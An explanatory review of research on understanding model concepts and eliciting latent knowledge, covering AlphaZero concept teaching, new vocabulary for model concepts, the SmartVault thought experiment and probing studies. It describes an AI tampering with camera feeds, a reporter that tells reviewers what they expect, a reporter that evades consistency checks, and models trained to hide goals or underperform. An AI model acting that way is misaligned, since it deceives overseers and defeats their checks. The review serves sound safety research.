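Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from them. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions that meet its conditions. The earlier version chose the same move as the finished version in less than 20 percent of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

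Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, including when the test used random positions. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the vectors.

The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with games by grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions:

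novelty = error when rebuilding from human games − error when rebuilding from AlphaZero's games

They kept a vector only if this was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed another 27.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the original vectors passed both filters.

The novelty score is weaker evidence than the teaching test. The researchers found the vectors in AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions had an advantage from the start. The score also measures only what people play, so a plan that grandmasters understood but avoided as too risky would look novel. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly subjective, because any new idea will resemble known ones such as a long-term sacrifice.

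### Four grandmasters

To see whether people could learn the concepts, the researchers recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. The researchers did not give them a name or description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

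| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

The last gain fits a score of 7 out of 16, so the 15 is probably a misprint. If so, the four together went from 13 to 24 correct solutions out of 52. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

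Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But eight scores rose and two fell, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and those changes can't produce an ordinary standard error below about 0.3. With a standard error of about 0.3, the gain would still be statistically significant, though much less decisively. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls does not rule out chance, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11 percent of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

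The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other AlphaZero positions, although it did include that comparison for the student programs. The grandmasters may simply have learned that the answer was usually a strange-looking move and searched for one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for moves that are not obvious. They fairly call the study a proof of concept. The results make it plausible that people can learn a machine's concept from examples, but can't show which concept the grandmasters learned.

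### An idea that resists description

On one concept, a grandmaster improved from none out of four to two out of four. The researchers print two puzzles for this concept. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, which invited Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently pointless detour drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

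In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice on the side of the board where its own king stood. Players usually avoid opening lines near their own king.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics that exploit the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit many good chess plans. They admit that it may not fully capture the idea and that the similarity between the two puzzles is not immediately clear. They also drew a graph of labelled concepts that linked the vector to controlling space and recapturing material, both of which every strong player knows. A reader could find the description and the graph convincing without getting any better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

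### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for concepts that people and models do not share, instead of forcing those concepts into existing words. The new words would cover both machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that machines need to learn. This is a practical approach to a problem that alignment theorists study as translation between ontologies.

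Hewitt and colleagues argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume that a model's concept matches their own. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. If the new name were a short word, it would also be easy to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat".

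To show how this could work, Hewitt and colleagues added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained only the new word's embedding, so Gemma behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent.

In one experiment, the word, written here as good-M, stood for a response that Gemma itself would rate as good. The researchers had Gemma write several responses to each instruction and score them. They then trained the word's embedding so that asking for a good-M response made the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. By its own scoring, Gemma's responses averaged 3.8 out of 5 when it was prompted for "extremely good-M" responses and 3.2 when it was prompted for "extremely not good-M" ones.

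When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe, the good-M response was an effusive recipe, while the not good-M response was a refusal to provide unsafe recipes. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the new word seemed to capture part of Gemma's standard. The word also worked with "not", a combination the training had not covered.

The gap of 0.6 points is modest, partly because Gemma tends to give everything a 4. The experiment compared two phrases containing the new word, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary word "good" would have done as well. The word also didn't reveal Gemma's standard, which people had to infer from the responses, much as the grandmasters had to infer a concept from puzzles. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness.

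They also consider the objection that a long enough description in existing words would suffice. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other words. That is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't support their title's claim that people *can't* understand AI without new ones. The stronger argument for a new label is that readers would have reason to suspect that the model's meaning differs from their own. GPT-4o's definition of ABAB gave them no reason to suspect this.

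### What people infer from a set of examples

Examples can show a difference in use that a definition hides, and they can convey a concept that nobody can define. But the examples in any set share many features, and the reader has to work out which ones matter to the model. A definition can rule some of them out, for instance by stating that the background of a photograph is irrelevant.

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested how 59 participants handled this with a simulated AI system. The system classified photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. It explained each verdict by showing five other photographs that supposedly activated it in a similar way. The similar photographs in the dermatology experiment were the same general kind of explanation.

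Each set of five either kept or varied each of four features of the original photograph: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, what they were doing, and the background. A varied feature matched the original in only two or three of the five. If all five shared a feature, participants were meant to infer that the system used it. The background did not affect the danger, so a system that relied on it might fail in a new place. In 128 trials, participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

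| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction faced | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants sensibly preferred the system to keep the three relevant features. They should also have preferred varied backgrounds, but their ratings for varied and repeated backgrounds did not differ significantly. A rough calculation from the reported test gives a plausible range from a 0.3-point preference for varied backgrounds to a 3.1-point preference for repeated ones, so a substantial preference for variation is very unlikely. Only five of the 59 participants rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher, while 14 rated repeated backgrounds higher by at least that much.

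When the distance from the tracks varied, participants rated the system higher if the background stayed the same. That combination should have made them most suspicious, because it suggests that the system has learned to recognise the place instead of the danger. A training video had warned them that photographs could be too similar and that this raised doubts about whether the system would recognise other images.

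Müller and Klausing conclude that such explanations might not enable people to draw valid conclusions about a system's internal representations. Their caution is appropriate because they asked participants to rate the system's performance, not to identify the features it used. Some participants may have noticed the repeated background but not thought it important. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered an easier question, whether the photographs showed the things that matter for danger. The participants were also not railway or AI specialists.

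Müller and Klausing cite several other experiments in which example images did help people detect that a system relied on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on a medical scan. Those explanations typically isolated the feature in a small patch of the image, whereas people viewing the railway photographs had to notice a repetition across five whole scenes and then recognise it as a fault. A more direct check would be to replace only the background, keeping the person and the tracks the same, and see whether the verdict changes. The clinic could similarly crop the ruler out of its photograph.

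## The vault thought experiment and answers fitted to the reviewer

Replacing the background of a railway photograph is a useful test because people can see whether the person in it is in danger. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI system to answer honestly when its reviewers can't check the answer by looking. Their report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, uses the example of an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond.

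### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

An AI system operates the vault's doors, locks and other machinery. Part of it, the predictor, uses the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. One sequence might stop a robber, while another might let the robber take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos would show a diamond on its pedestal.

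The predictor can predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft only if its internal state somehow reflects the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They propose adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answered honestly, people could reject the second sequence without understanding how the tampering worked.

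But training could produce either of two reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. People have their own network, in which one variable might be the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

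The direct translator works out the human's variables from the predictor's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports whether the diamond is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that belief. The table shows how the two would answer in four invented cases.

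| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label: diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters (training) | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view (training) | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber tapes a photograph over the lens (training) | Photograph with visible tape | No | No | No |
| The system replaces the video feed (after training) | Diamond | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

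If the loss is the number of answers that differ from the human labels, both reporters have a loss of 0 on the three training cases, so those labels don't favour the honest reporter. If the fourth case were accidentally included in the training data with its wrong label, the direct translator's loss would rise to 1 and the human simulator's would stay at 0.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into theorems. They count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world:

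honest answer about Y = the value y that maximises P(Y = y | what the system observes)

They prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system will be an "evaluation simulator", their general version of the human simulator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, training can still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems.

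The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it gives no probability of failure. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, so the practical question is whether developers can make the honest reporter the easier one to find.

### A predictor with no diamond in it

The direct translator described above works because the predictor records what is at each point in space, so the translator can find the diamond in that record. An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world, and ontology mismatch occurs when nothing in the predictor's ontology clearly corresponds to "the diamond". The predictor might represent atoms or fields but not solid objects. It might also work at a higher level than people do, for example by predicting events from principles about how ideas spread without representing any individual's beliefs.

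Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which people would not recognise the predictor's variables as abstractions of any kind. They point out that large language models already contain a lot of computation that nobody can interpret. A human simulator attached to such a predictor would still use the word "diamond" fluently, because it takes the word's meaning from people.

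*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) may be the earliest account of the problem. Its example is an agent that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that does not contain atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. A programmer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the model, but de Blanc objects that the readings are only a proxy for what people care about. In the vault, such a goal would be "the camera shows a diamond", and tampering would achieve it.

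He proposes looking for a translation between the two models' states that makes them agree as closely as possible about observations and the effects of actions. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five. A search program matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle square almost equally between the two inner squares of the old model. The goal carried over as hoped, with a value of 1 for the right-hand square and 0 for the others.

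The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at either end, so it can identify the square that matters from its observations. In the vault, the observations are the same whether or not the diamond is there. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and Christiano and colleagues believe it is vulnerable to the same sort of counterexample as their own proposals.

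### More cameras and better-informed reviewers

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal through a game in which a "builder" suggests a training method and a "breaker" looks for a possible situation where that method would produce a dishonest reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method, because they want a method that works however the predictor is built. A counterexample therefore shows that a method can fail, but not that it usually would.

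Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting more raw evidence, for example by pointing cameras at one another, which would make it harder to tamper with all of them undetected. A sufficiently capable system might still find a plan that fools every sensor.

Reviewers could also gain an advantage by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. The operator labels the case correctly, and a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

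AI assistants could teach the reviewers that physics, but training a network to predict well may take far fewer resources than gaining the same knowledge through any process that produces explanations people can follow. If resources were limited, the reviewers would still lack some of the knowledge in the predictor, and the reporter could simulate the best-informed reviewer those resources allowed.

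The most ambitious proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's own model of the world that would most improve their predictions. People who adopted the resulting model could predict the video as well as the predictor does. But the best model might contain no variable for the diamond, in which case they could not use it to label the diamond's location. Given enough time, they might recognise which parts of the model correspond to a diamond, as someone given the universe's source code might by watching it run. Christiano and colleagues think this is plausible, but they have no procedure for confirming the match for every possible model. By contrast, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's unnamed ideas could at least compare their moves with the program's.

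### Penalties on the dishonest reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, developers can add a penalty that depends on how the reporter works:

total loss = loss on labelled questions + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. When both reporters match every label, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty.

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator, as long as those definitions are short.

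Christiano and colleagues show how this can fail in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A cell is alive at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is already alive and has two. Otherwise it is dead. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell. People see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they have names for recurring objects, such as "D", a five-cell object that moves diagonally.

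The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells behind each name, whereas the human simulator must store the rules people use, such as how D moves and how often one appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those rules take 10,000 bits, that people have names for five patterns, and that each pattern takes one bit per cell. If each pattern has 100 cells, the translator needs 500 bits and the penalty favours it. If each has 10,000 cells, the translator needs 50,000 bits, but the rules still take 10,000 because a rule like "moves diagonally" doesn't get longer as the pattern grows. The penalty then favours the human simulator.

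A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, since checking a larger pattern takes longer. But Christiano and colleagues find that counterexample less convincing, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude each time.

Reviewers could also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many cases. Suppose a robber always tries to steal the diamond. Overall, the system stops him 1 percent of the time and tampers with the camera 1 percent of the time. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera feed. For these sequences, the predictor predicts a 49 percent chance of tampering. People can see the repeated access but don't know it can corrupt the feed, so they still put the chance at 1 percent.

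In these cases the diamond looks safe about half the time. Either a successful defence or tampering could explain why it looks safe, and people consider the two equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports each about half the time, and almost never both, since one is enough to explain the video. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents, and in the predictor's model the two events are independent.

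| In cases with repeated memory access | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | about 25% |
| Reports that the diamond is safe | 1% | about 25% |
| Reports both | 0.5% | about 0.25% |
| Would report both if the two were independent | 0.5% | about 6% |

No single answer looks wrong, but over many cases a reviewer could notice that the human simulator reports both events far less often than chance would suggest. Penalising such patterns would favour the direct translator. (Christiano and colleagues say the human simulator reports both events 0.5 percent of the time, but their assumptions give about half that.)

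The counterexample is a reporter that starts from the human simulator's answers, searches for correlations that would look suspicious, and adjusts its answers to remove them while still fitting the video. To do this, it must find where human expectations are wrong. If that meant running the whole predictor many times, cheating would take more computation than translating honestly. But a much smaller model might reveal the same errors. In the report's example, the human network has size N, the smaller model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N, so the reporter could consult the smaller model many times and still use less computation than the direct translator. It would then pass the check and keep reporting a safe diamond whenever the camera was wrong. Christiano and colleagues admit that their case against consistency checks is "very far from watertight", and they still consider these checks promising.

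The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The direct translator gives different answers when the diamond is present and when it is missing behind a false video, while the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases. But a dishonest reporter could earn the same reward by varying its answers at random.

If Christiano and colleagues had to use a powerful system without a full solution, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. This seems sensible because a single honest reporter could expose the problem, but it offers no protection if all the reporters learn to simulate people.

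### Whether different minds form the same concepts

This problem would be easier if a good predictor were likely to contain something close to the human concept of a diamond. The alignment researcher Wentworth expects that it would. His natural abstraction hypothesis treats an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. For example, a diamond contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting what someone across the room will see takes only a few facts about its position, size and shape. Wentworth proposes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of minds and machines arrive at roughly the same ones.

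Wentworth's *Natural Latents* gives mathematical conditions under which one agent's concepts can always be translated into another's, and shows that no more general conditions guarantee this without further assumptions. Experiments would be needed to find out whether "diamond" meets these conditions in a particular predictor. Even if it does, the result only guarantees that a translation exists, and training could still produce the human simulator. Shared concepts would help mainly by keeping the direct translator short, so a complexity penalty would be more likely to favour it.

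There is some evidence of convergence. MIT researchers argue that very different AI models, including models of text and models of images, are developing similar internal representations because the same world produced both kinds of data (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Critics offer less reassuring explanations for shared concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes them almost entirely to similarities between the systems that share them. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current models are converging on the statistics of the world at a human scale, as human instruments and theories record it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position in between. It compares shared concepts to the similar body shapes that sharks and dolphins evolved separately, and suggests that the convergence may be real but might not hold under a different design or training method.

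In the vault example, the model and humans only have to share concepts of ordinary things such as diamonds and cameras, so a model trained largely on human data might share enough concepts even if the critics are right. Their objections matter more for predictors that learn mostly from other sources, or that go far beyond human understanding of the vault's machinery.

### Recovering right answers from models that give wrong ones

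Researchers can't yet test a predictor that understands the world far better than they do, but they can build models that contain the right answer and give a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models, using eight base models and 12 sets of questions. Each model answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so he would accept 21 + 14 = 45 and reject 21 + 14 = 35.

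The researchers then trained simple probes on the models' activations to tell true statements from false ones. The hardest test used probes that had learned only from Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They compared each probe with a floor, from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and a ceiling, from one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts:

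share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The best kind of probe averaged 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 89 percent when it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions. A related method, which detects unusual activation patterns and used no examples of Bob's errors, distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

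The experiment has the same ambiguity as the vault. On Alice's questions, the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. This is encouraging because it shows that simple training can find the truthful signal even when the labels don't require it.

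But Bob's errors followed fixed rules, so the models were not simulating a deceived reviewer. The questions were also about things like sums and capital cities, for which the models probably already had concepts close to human ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested what happens when a model's output differs from its knowledge, but not ontology mismatch.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis (2026)* comes closer to the human simulator by separating truth from what the user expects to hear. In the main experiments, on Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four. They did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies that reversed the usual link between truth and the user's expectations. One explanation is that the probes had partly learned to detect what the user expected, the fault Christiano and colleagues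 feared in a reporter.

A probe can also respond to style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs (2026)* found that probes trained on a narrow set of examples seemed to rely on signs such as hedging and shorter replies. Probes trained on more varied examples worked beyond those signs, but the researchers could not say exactly what these probes were detecting.

Newer probes do better in most cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes only on statements that were false in context, then tested them on cases where a model misreported something about itself or its own views. For politically motivated falsehoods, the AUROC was at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The probes also identified the hidden goals of most models deliberately trained to have one. The exception was a model trained to underperform in mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.63, not far above chance.

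In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often a probe found them. Nobody could do that for a predictor that knew more than its reviewers. A probe trained on human labels could also have the same faults as the reporter, and so could a system that describes activations in words. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. Five years later, Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, and they avoid ontology mismatch by assuming that the system and its developers use the same variables. They ask what it would mean, without that assumption, for a system to answer honestly about something that matches nothing in its model of the world.
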